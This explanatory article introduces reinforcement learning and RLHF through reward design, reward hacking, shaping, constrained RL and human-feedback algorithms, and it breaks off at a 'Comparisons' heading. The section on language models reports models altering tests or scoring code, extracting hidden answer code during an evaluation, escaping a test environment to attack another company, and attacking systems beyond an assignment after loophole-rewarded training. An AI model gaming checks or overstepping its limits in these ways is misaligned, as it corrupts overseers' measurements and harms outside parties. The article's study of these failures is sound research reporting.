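# Reinforcement learning with human feedback, and its use where an automatic reward is not enough

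## What is reinforcement learning, and where does its reward come from?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much total reward as possible. The reward is a number that a program normally computes, such as a game score, the distance a robot has walked, or a penalty for using fuel. Reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) bases some or all of the reward on people's responses to what the system does. RLHF is best known for its use in chatbots, but the idea predates that use and isn't specific to text. One proposed use is spacecraft collision avoidance, where an operator has to weigh safety against fuel use and the spacecraft's mission, and no formula for doing so is obviously right.

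*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, distinguishes RL from supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, in which a system learns from examples labeled with the correct answer. In RL, nobody has to know the correct action as long as somebody can score the outcome. This is a big advantage in unfamiliar territory, but it also means that what the system learns depends heavily on the score. The system also has to put effort into trying new actions to find good ones, while still using the good ones it has already found.

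### The loop

At each step the system (the literature calls it the agent) receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new state, and the cycle starts again. Written out, a run looks like this:

s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, s_2, a_2, r_2, …

Here r_0 is the reward for action a_0. Sutton and Barto number it r_1, and both conventions are common. The environment is everything outside the agent. The steps can be successive stages of a decision instead of equal intervals of clock time. This suits a satellite, because the question of whether to maneuver comes up again whenever new tracking data arrive.

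The usual formal model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It adds a table of probabilities for what happens next, given the current state and action, and it requires the state to contain everything about the past that affects the future. Sutton and Barto's example is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) recharge. The reward is +1 for each can collected and -3 if the battery dies during a search and someone has to rescue the robot.

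Real sensors rarely show the whole state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, therefore starts from a more general case, in which the agent receives only observations and uses each one to update an internal state. One such internal state is a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. Satellite operators routinely work with this kind of uncertainty. They can't see whether two objects will collide tomorrow, so they estimate the probability and revise it as tracking improves.

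Four more terms complete the vocabulary.

The *policy*, written π, is the rule the system uses to choose actions. For each state, it gives a probability to each possible action. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network.

The *return* is the total reward collected over one run, with later rewards sometimes discounted:

G = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. Discounting gives more weight to earlier rewards, and it can also keep the return of an endless run finite, which makes it easier to compare with other returns. For example, a run that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever has an infinite return without discounting, but a return of exactly 10 with γ = 0.9.

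The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. Because value includes later rewards, a state with no immediate reward can still have a high value if rewarding states tend to follow it.

With these in hand, the whole aim of RL fits on one line. Find the policy π that makes

J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t]

as large as possible. The sum is the return. The E takes its average over everything uncertain: where the run starts, how the environment behaves, and which actions the policy happens to draw.

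### A satellite with two decisions

A small example shows all of this at work. Its numbers are fictitious and serve only to illustrate the arithmetic.

A satellite gets a warning 24 hours before another object will pass dangerously close. It can fire its thruster now, for a reward of −1, or wait 12 hours for better tracking data, which will confirm the threat with probability 0.2 and otherwise clear it. Firing the thruster then gives a reward of −3, because a small change in speed has less time to move the satellite a safe distance away. If the threat is confirmed and the satellite does not fire, the reward is −100. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

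| Plan | Return if the threat clears (0.8) | Return if the data confirm it (0.2) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn early | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Wait, and burn only if confirmed | 0 | -3 | -0.6 |
| Never burn | 0 | -100 | -20 |

Waiting is best. (There is a fourth plan, to wait and then burn whatever the data show. It costs 3 every time, so it loses to burning early.)

Working backward through the values gives the same answer. In a confirmed threat, the choice is between -3 and -100, so that state has a value of -3 under the best policy. A cleared threat has a value of 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.2 × (-3) + 0.8 × 0 = -0.6, which is better than the -1 of an early burn. This step applies the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the reward now plus the expected value of whatever comes next. Much of RL consists of ways to solve or approximate this equation.

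An expected return is an average over many runs, so it may not match the result of any single run. Waiting has an expected penalty of 0.6, but a satellite that waits receives no penalty four times out of five and a penalty of 3 one time in five. Over a hundred warnings, the penalties total 100 for burning early, about 60 for waiting and about 2,000 for never burning.

Leaving out the discount is also a choice, and a sensible one here. The run ends after two decisions, so the total reward is finite without a discount, and adding one would make a collision count for less just because it happens 12 hours later.

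### How a policy improves

The calculation above used the probability 0.2. A learning system typically does not have that number. It has runs, each with a return at the end, and it has to get from there to a better policy. (For satellites the runs would take place in a simulator, for the obvious reason.)

Policy gradient methods do this directly. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, which in a neural network are its connection weights. The system plays out a run, and for every action taken the method works out which small change to θ would most increase the probability of taking that action again in that state. It then moves θ in that direction, by an amount proportional to the return that followed:

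θ ← θ + α G ∇ln π(a | s, θ)

Here α is a small step size, and ∇ln π is the direction just described, divided by the action's current probability. Without the division, an action that the policy already takes often would get more updates and could come to dominate just because it is taken often. Ronald Williams published this rule, called REINFORCE, in 1992. Most versions also subtract a baseline from G, typically an estimate of the expected return from that state, so that an action becomes more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse.

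In the satellite example every return is zero or negative, so subtracting a baseline makes the updates easier to interpret. Suppose the policy starts by picking each of the three plans a third of the time, which gives an average return of -7.2. Relative to that average, burning early scores +6.2, waiting scores +6.6 and never burning scores -12.8. The system therefore first learns to stop ignoring threats, and learns almost nothing yet about whether burning early or waiting is better.

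That comes later and more slowly. Once the policy splits its choices evenly between burning early and waiting, the baseline has risen to -0.8. Burning early then averages 0.2 below the baseline, and waiting averages 0.2 above it. But a single run of waiting returns either 0 or -3, so one waiting run in five produces a large update against the better plan. The updates favor waiting only when averaged over many runs. Sutton and Barto name this noise as the main weakness of plain REINFORCE because it can make learning slow.

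The rule uses only the value of G, so the arithmetic is the same whether a physics simulator, a scoreboard or a person produced it.

### Who writes the reward

In reinforcement learning, the reward is an input that the designer chooses. The usual diagram of the loop can obscure this because it shows the reward as an arrow from the environment to the agent, next to the arrow for the next state. This makes the reward look like a fact about the world.

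Textbooks disagree on whether the reward is computed inside or outside the agent. Sutton and Barto put the computation outside, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Murphy puts it inside, where the agent compares its internal state with a goal. This disagreement is only about where to draw the boundary, since someone has to design the reward either way. Sutton and Barto write of designing the part of the environment that computes it, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) state in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a system designer has to define it.

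A robot in a maze shows how much the choice of reward matters. If the robot gets -1 for every step until it escapes, the best policy is the shortest way out. If it instead gets +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount, every run that ends in an escape has a return of 1. An escape in ten steps then earns no more than one in ten thousand, so the reward doesn't favor speed. Sutton and Barto set this second case as an exercise in which the robot shows no improvement and the student has to work out whether the designer ever communicated the goal.

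The satellite's numbers divide in the same way. The 0.2 is part of the environment. It depends on the orbits and the quality of the tracking, and an operator could check it against enough past warnings. The 1, the 3 and the 100 make up the reward, and somebody chose them. The 1 and the 3 can at least be based on measured fuel use. The 100 treats one collision as being as bad as a hundred early burns, a judgment that tracking data cannot confirm or refute. Changing these three numbers can change which plan is best.

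Reinforcement learning is based on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the assumption that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. This assumption has worked very well, but it requires the designer to put collision risk, fuel and lost observing time on one scale before learning begins.

An *automatic reward* is one that a program computes without a person judging the behavior. The can-collecting robot has one, and so does any chess program that learns from wins and losses. Automatic rewards differ in how often they provide information. A *sparse* reward is zero nearly all the time. Chess is the standard example, with +1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. A *dense* reward gives some guidance at most steps, as when a robot learning to walk earns reward at every moment in proportion to its forward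 motion.

Sparse rewards are often easier to get right, because the designer only has to recognize success or failure, but they are harder to learn from. If a simulated satellite receives -100 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and collisions are as rare in the simulator as in orbit, then almost every run returns 0 and the system has no way to tell good decisions from bad ones. One remedy is to make the reward dense, such as by adding a small penalty at every step that grows with the estimated chance of collision.

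Reshaping a reward can make learning easier, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the new reward often reinforces behavior that merely tends to accompany success. A chess program that earns points for captures may learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. Sutton and Barto prefer to leave the reward alone and put the designer's hunches elsewhere, such as in the system's initial estimate of how valuable each state is. A wrong hunch does less harm there, because experience can correct the estimate but not the reward.

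According to Sutton and Barto, designers often arrive at a reward by trial and error. The designer writes a reward, trains the system, and, if the resulting behavior is unsatisfactory, adjusts the reward and trains again. The designer's own sense of good behavior guides these adjustments. Human judgment therefore already shapes the automatic reward, but slowly and through one person's attempts to express it as a formula.

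RLHF gets its reward more directly, from people's reactions to the system's behavior. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, a person defines and refines the objective while the system learns, whereas ordinary RL fixes it in advance. The loop and J(π) stay the same. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes what the system then optimizes as a "proxy reward" for human preferences. Even though this reward comes from people, it is only a stand-in for what they want.

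## When is an automatic reward not enough?

An automatic reward works well when a program can recognize success quickly and correctly, as it can in chess. It works poorly in four situations. People may not know how to write the goal as a formula. A formula may exist but measure only a proxy for the goal. Success may be so rare that the system has nothing to learn from. Or the goal may combine conflicting aims, and nobody has stated how much each one counts.

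When an automatic reward falls short, designers should often write a better one. Two well-developed tools for this are reward shaping, which adds hints to a sparse reward, and constrained RL, which replaces some weights with limits, but both help less than designers might hope.

### Goals that nobody can write as a formula

Some goals are easy to recognize but hard to define. Kaufmann and colleagues give the examples of a household robot and a self-driving car in a busy city. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines the car in detail. A good drive depends on progress toward the destination, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to find a way to measure each of these and combine the measurements into one number.

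Leaving something out of the reward because it is hard to measure gives it a value of zero. A car rewarded for progress but not comfort may learn to accelerate and brake so sharply that the ride is miserable.

It's also hard to tell whether a finished formula is right. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure the fit between a reward and the interests of the people it affects. They point out that people can sometimes easily say which of two drives is better, even though they struggle to score either one consistently.

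A satellite operator faces a milder version of this problem. Fuel use and the estimated chance of collision can be expressed as numbers, but the value of an observation that a maneuver interrupts is less clear. For example, losing one image of empty ocean hardly matters unless someone was searching that area for a ship.

### Formulas that measure a stand-in

When designers can't measure the goal, they usually measure something close to it, which can go wrong. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. It used the score as the reward, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, hitting them just as they reappeared. It caught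 fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

This happened ten years ago in a video game, but the same problem can occur in other settings. The learning algorithm worked properly, but the reward it optimized was flawed. Earning high reward through behavior the designers did not want is usually called *reward hacking*, though Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it blames the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed formula. OpenAI suggested several remedies, including having people rate the agent's runs, and thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling.

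How close does a stand-in have to be before it's safe to optimize? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a formal answer. Take the true reward and a proxy, with expected returns J_1 and J_2. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′).

In words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true return.

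"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the owner values all three rooms equally, a reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable, since no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worse for the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Small changes in value can matter too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) scores higher than cleaning the kitchen.

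The robot here either takes an action or does not, but most policies in current RL assign probabilities to actions, and for those the result is much stricter. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that choose according to the current state, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same return and so contains no information.

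The reason is that an expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, where each weight is how often the policy takes that action there (discounted where appropriate). Small changes to a policy's probabilities can shift these frequencies in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two rewards agree on all of those directions, some change will raise one return and lower the other.

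The satellite from the previous section shows this in numbers. Suppose an unanswered threat really deserves a penalty of 1,000 and the designer writes 100. On the three plans in the original table the two rewards agree completely: waiting is best, burning early comes next and never burning is worst. Now consider a slightly unreliable version of waiting, which leaves one confirmed threat in a hundred unanswered. Under the designer's reward it returns

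0.2 × (0.99 × (-3) + 0.01 × (-100)) = -0.794,

which beats the -1 of burning early. Under the true reward it returns about -2.59, which is much worse than burning early. A training run that moved from early burns to this policy would show steady improvement while the satellite became less safe.

Skalse and colleagues note that the theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. For any finite list of policies in which at least two behave differently, useful unhackable proxies always exist. But the theorem's conclusion still holds even among nearly optimal policies or nearly deterministic ones.

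The definition is also strict. It counts any disagreement, however small, even over policies that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would undervalue a solution to climate change, but this hardly matters because the robot won't find one. Skalse and colleagues write that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, and that reward hacking had so far usually been avoidable in practice. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built flawed rewards by hand and found hacking in five of nine settings. In some of these experiments, the true reward first rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed, so early success is weak evidence of a good reward.

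A looser definition may be closer to what a designer wants to know. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy, so it would have been better not to optimize the proxy.

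Neither definition depends on who wrote the proxy, so a reward learned from people's judgments can be hackable too.

### Reward hacking in language models

Language models that write software often train on verifiable rewards, which are automatic rewards from a check of correctness such as a set of tests. The code either passes or fails, but it can pass without solving the problem, so an automatic reward may not be enough. A model that can run code also has far more ways to interfere with the check than a model steering a boat in a racing game. NIST, the US standards agency, makes this point about evaluations and cites cases in which models changed the tests or the scoring code.

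Cheating can greatly affect measurements of a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) at which the model succeeds half the time. METR counts as cheating any behavior that improves the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the estimated time horizon depended on how it counted those attempts.

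| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They come from an evaluation, so they don't show what reward the model received in training. But an automatic reward that checked only the final score would have counted the cheating as success.

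Brad Knox, who led the driving review, has also looked at the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. He and two co-authors examined how OpenAI graded the test, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of Fortune's reporting. An agent that couldn't answer a question received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for what the agents did.

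Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, and cheating goes unnoticed with probability q. An agent that can't solve the task then scores 0 if it admits failure and q on average if it cheats, so it has nothing to lose by cheating. If detected cheating instead carries a penalty greater than q/(1 - q), admitting failure scores higher on average. The penalty must exceed 1 if half of all cheating goes unnoticed, and 9 if nine-tenths does. But to set the penalty, the designer has to estimate q, which requires knowing how much cheating went unnoticed.

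Reward hacking during training can also change how a model behaves in other situations. Financiarul describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes. The model became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers. Anthropic had reported related findings in November 2025, in a study of reward hacking in its production training.

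Rates of reward hacking vary widely between models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which tested leading models on 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Twenty-five scenarios is a small sample of what a model might do. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself, though it developed some of its newer tests with Nvidia, whose models were among the worst performers.

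A gap that wide suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce the problem. But METR warns that if future models show far less misbehavior, they may have learned to avoid detection.

### Success too rare to learn from

A reward can measure exactly the right thing and still be useless for training. One example is a penalty that a simulated satellite receives only when it collides. Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate behavior that seems to lead toward success.

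The extra reward can change which policy is best. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the boat race in these terms, with the targets as a shaping reward for progress around the course. The same thing can happen in the satellite example if a designer adds a penalty of 3 times the estimated chance of collision for every 12 hours that the satellite carries the risk. Waiting then incurs an extra penalty of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so its expected return falls from -0.6 to -1.2. Burning early, which still returns -1, becomes the best plan, even though waiting is better under the original reward.

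Andrew Ng and colleagues published a fix in 1999, *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and sets the potential to zero at the end of every run. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

γΦ(s′) - Φ(s).

With γ = 1, the potentials in between cancel when summed over a run, leaving -Φ(s_0), which depends only on where the run started. With a discount, the same cancellation works for the discounted return. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A boat that goes around in a circle returns to the same potential and gets no extra reward.

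For the satellite, the potential could be -3 times the estimated chance of collision. It starts at -0.6. If new tracking data rule out a collision, the satellite receives a useful signal of +0.6 long before any collision could occur. The expected returns become -0.4 for burning early, 0 for waiting and -19.4 for never burning. Each is 0.6 higher than before, so waiting is still best.

Potential-based shaping solves the problem of sparse rewards, at least when somebody can think of a helpful potential. Yet designers often don't use it. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on RL for driving and judged that 13 of them shaped their rewards, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the center of the lane or for steering straight at all times. Of the eight they examined closely, none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged.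 A penalty for changing lanes is reasonable on an ordinary road, but it can discourage the car from moving over when a pedestrian is about to step off the curb.

Ng's shaping method can speed up learning toward a goal, but even perfect shaping can't correct a wrong goal. The method is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies under the original reward, including any mistakes in that ranking.

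### Aims that conflict without stated weights

Even if every part of the goal has a good measurement and success is common enough to learn from, the designer still has to choose how to weight the parts. In the satellite example, changing one number is enough to change the best plan.

| Costs | Burn early | Wait, and burn only if confirmed | Never burn | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: late burn 3, unanswered threat 100 | -1 | -0.6 | -20 | Wait |
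| Late burn 6, unanswered threat 100 | -1 | -1.2 | -20 | Burn early |
| Late burn 3, unanswered threat 2 | -1 | -0.6 | -0.4 | Never burn |

Each plan is best under some set of weights, and no amount of training will reveal which set is right.

The exact weights don't always affect which plan is best. If a late burn is weighted at 3, any penalty above 3 for an unanswered threat makes waiting the best plan, so people who disagree about whether the penalty should be 100 or 1,000 can still agree on what to do. But those two penalties rank imperfect policies differently, as the unreliable version of waiting showed, and a learning system's policies are imperfect throughout training.

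One way to check a weight is to convert it into a level of risk. If we ignore the option of waiting, the choice is between an early burn, which always carries a penalty of 1, and doing nothing, which carries a penalty of 100 if the threat is real. The two break even when the chance of a real threat is 1 in 100. If the 100 were replaced by 2, they would break even at 1 in 2, so the operator would accept up to even odds of disaster to avoid one early burn. Hardly anyone would agree to that, although 2 doesn't look outrageous in a reward formula.

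Knox and colleagues applied this kind of check to published driving rewards. They could do the calculation for nine of the rewards they studied closely. They first compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

They then estimated how often a car could crash before it would earn a higher reward by staying parked, and compared this with a rough estimate of the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would still have earned more by driving. The estimates are rough, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

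One defense of these low penalties is that if the collision penalty is too high, a car that still drives badly may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can begin with a better policy, or start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Still, the defense suggests how designers chose the weights. All eight research groups that described their design process had arrived at the reward by trial and error, which finds weights that produce learning but doesn't ensure that they match anyone's view of acceptable risk.

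Even careful designers would face disagreement, because passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators may weigh speed and safety differently. Knox and colleagues expect the right balance to vary by region and vehicle.

Constrained RL avoids some of this by replacing a weight with a limit. It looks for the policy that makes J_r(π) as large as possible while keeping

J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected return, J_c is the expected total of some cost and d is the largest acceptable amount of that cost. For the satellite, J_r could be the negative of fuel cost and J_c the chance of leaving a real threat unanswered. Nobody then has to say how many burns a collision is worth. This suits cases where a regulator or an operator already has a limit in mind, and Skalse and colleagues mention constrained RL as a possible alternative to plain reward maximization.

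The limit can lead to a policy that no operator would want. If d is 1 percent, the policy that uses the least fuel is to wait for better data and then leave one in twenty confirmed threats unanswered. The chance of an unanswered threat is then 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, exactly the limit, and expected fuel use is 0.57 instead of 0.6. A person who asks for a risk of at most 1 percent probably doesn't want the satellite to use up that allowance by staying put when a threat is confirmed. The designer can add another rule for confirmed threats, but then has to decide how certain a threat must be before the rule applies.

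A limit also works only if the program estimates the limited quantity accurately. If it underestimates the chance of collision, the policy can satisfy the constraint in the program's calculations while the real chance is above the limit. Any aims that remain in J_r, such as fuel and lost observing time, still need weights against each other. In the boat race, a limit on crashes would have made the boat stop hitting its competitors, but the boat could have kept circling.

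## In what forms can a person's response enter the learning?

A person can respond to a learning system by praising or scolding what it just did, marking an action right or wrong, choosing the better of two runs, or taking over the controls. Before an algorithm can use any of these responses, its designer has to decide what they mean. Even pressing a "good" button could mean a reward for the system to collect, a sign that the action was better than usual, or evidence that the action was correct. Each interpretation leads to a different update, and some can teach behavior that the trainer didn't want.

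### Why praise can't simply be added up

The simplest approach is to treat praise as the reward in the ordinary RL loop and train the system to maximize its return. This can fail even if each of the person's responses makes sense on its own.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. The participants watched 24 separate moves and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats, which the researchers coded from -1 to +1. A dog could follow the path, cut back through the garden and start again. For 36 of the 39 people, the responses to this six-step loop had a positive total, with an average of +1.20. A dog that maximized its total reward would keep repeating the loop and never enter the house.

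Watching a single dog improve helped only partly. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days, and on the last day it walked the loop. The total was still positive for 24 of them. They praised correct steps less as the dog improved but did not stop praising them.

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because the rewards around any circle cancel out, but a person would find this very hard to do. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) point out in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that if only the final outcome matters, the teacher has to make the total reward independent of the route. That means remembering everything the dog has earned so far and taking back the right amount whenever it retreats.

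Discounting future rewards can help keep a dog from circling for praise instead of going home. Suppose praise is worth +1 and a scolding -1, and the direct route home takes five praised steps. Each lap of the loop has three praised steps, then two scolded ones, then one praised one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, circling forever returns about 7.4 and going straight home returns about 4.5. With γ = 0.8, circling returns only 2.5 and going home returns 3.4, so the dog goes home.

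Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, named this the "positive circuits" problem and traced it to people's tendency to give more praise than criticism. They concluded that tasks that end at a goal need heavy discounting of human reward. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that earlier researchers had been discounting this way, though no one had remarked on the pattern. The discount factor γ is rarely below 0.9 with programmed rewards, but projects that used human reward had often set it at 0.7 or 0.75.

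Heavy discounting makes an agent give little weight to later rewards, so Knox and Stone also tried removing the end of the task. If the agent starts again after reaching the goal, finishing no longer stops it from receiving praise. This worked well in simple tasks, even with little discounting. But when the agent mostly updated its estimates for situations close to its current one, as it might have to in a larger problem, excess praise caused problems again.

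### Praise as something to predict

Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. It avoids the loop by not adding up future praise.

The trainer watches the agent and presses one key for good behavior and another for bad. TAMER uses these signals to fit a model Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the trainer's response to action a in state s. The agent then takes whichever action has the highest predicted response. In the simplest version, Ĥ is a weighted sum of features φ(s, a), such as the heights of the columns in a game of Tetris. After a signal h, the weights w change by

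w ← w + α (h - Ĥ(s, a)) φ(s, a).

If the trainer responds more positively than the model predicted, the prediction rises. If the trainer gives no feedback, the weights stay the same, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

This amounts to RL with γ = 0, but the agent can still behave sensibly over the long run if the trainer considers an action's later consequences before responding, as Knox and Stone assume. The trainer also needs to respond promptly. In tasks with several actions per second, TAMER spreads each signal over the recent actions that the trainer could have been responding to, allowing for a reaction time of at least 0.2 seconds.

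Nine people used praise to train TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the best comparable algorithm without a trainer cleared 5. Other algorithms eventually did far better, including one that cleared more than 580,000 lines per game after 3,000 games of practice. In a second task, in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, TAMER's early advantage over a well-tuned RL algorithm disappeared after about five attempts.

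TAMER relies on the trainer's foresight, which would be a problem for the satellite. A trainer who sees it wait for better tracking data has to judge whether waiting was wise before knowing the outcome. Knox and Stone left tasks with hidden or delayed results for future work.

### Praise relative to usual behavior

TAMER also works best if the trainer's standards stay fixed, but people often praise a beginner for something they'd criticize in an expert. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people do this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), using another virtual dog that had to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. Participants first watched the dog behave badly, acceptably or well. In every case, the dog then took the same acceptable but slow route, and participants responded to its first step on a scale from -50 to +50.

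| The dog's earlier behavior | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: walked through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Acceptable: avoided them by a slow route | -18.3 | -23.5 |
| Good: avoided them by the shortest route | -10.8 | -18 |

The same step earned praise from a bad dog's trainers and criticism from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore interpret feedback as an estimate of the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behavior in that state:

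A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s).

V(s) is the value of state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following that policy.

The satellite's early burn shows that an advantage can change sign. Burning early went from 6.2 above the average return to 0.2 below it as the policy learned not to ignore threats. A trainer who praised early burns at first and criticized them later would be giving correct feedback both times.

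MacGlashan and colleagues built this into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It uses the policy gradient update from REINFORCE, with the trainer's feedback f in place of the return minus its baseline:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ln π(a | s, θ).

Praise makes an action more likely and criticism makes it less likely, without a reward model. As the policy settles on a good action, that action's advantage shrinks to zero, so the trainer can gradually stop responding without undoing what the system has learned.

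In TAMER, fading praise can lead an agent to abandon a correct behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues taught a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, using many quick rewards that added up to a large signal. They then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it one ordinary reward, it moved forward. The reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so the predicted reward for staying still fell below the predicted reward for moving. With COACH, any praise for staying still would have made the robot more likely to do so.

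COACH learned all five behaviors the trainer tried to teach the robot, each in less than two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. But the trainer was one of the researchers and used training strategies that suited COACH, so this isn't strong evidence that an ordinary user would see the same difference.

The dog experiment also doesn't show that people report advantages accurately. When a dog that always takes the slow route takes it again, it has done no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is zero. Yet participants gave it an average of -18.3. People seem to compare the dog partly with its past behavior and partly with what they want it to do.

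If the feedback matches the advantage on average, the basic COACH update converges to a policy that no small change would improve. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave suboptimally even with advantage feedback. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for advantage feedback and two other kinds.

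### Labels on actions

A trainer's "good" can also mean simply that the action was correct. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), treat each response as a label of "right" or "wrong" that may contain a mistake. Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action in a given state. If the action was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, the probability that it is good is

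C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 - C)^Δ).

Two "right" labels give a 94 percent probability that the action is right if the trainer is correct 80 percent of the time, but only 60 percent if the trainer is correct 55 percent of the time. One "right" and one "wrong" cancel out.

Policy shaping combines two sets of probabilities for which action is best, one based on the person's labels and the other learned from an automatic reward. It multiplies the two probabilities for each action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The labels are not part of the return, so the agent can't increase its return by repeating a loop of praised actions. More labels in a state only make the agent more certain about what to do there.

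Griffith and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher labeled every action correctly, policy shaping beat three other ways of using the feedback, including adding it to the reward, in both games. When the teacher labeled only half the actions and 80 percent of those labels were correct, policy shaping still came first in Frogger but not in Pac-Man.

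In one study, real teachers were better than a simulated one. Cederborg and colleagues had 26 people label the moves in recorded Pac-Man games, and used the labels to train agents over 1,000 games. On one board, the agents scored 413 on average with human labels, 372 with labels from a program that had a winning strategy, and 354 with no labels. The program marked moves as wrong if they differed from its strategy, even when they would also have won, whereas people accepted more than one good way to play.

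The human teachers said nothing about 30 percent of the moves, leaving it unclear what their silence meant. When Cederborg and colleagues told some teachers that the agent would treat silence as approval, the average score on the same board fell to 371, compared with 410 for teachers told that silence would count as criticism. The instructions given to trainers can therefore matter as much as having a trainer.

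### Comparisons

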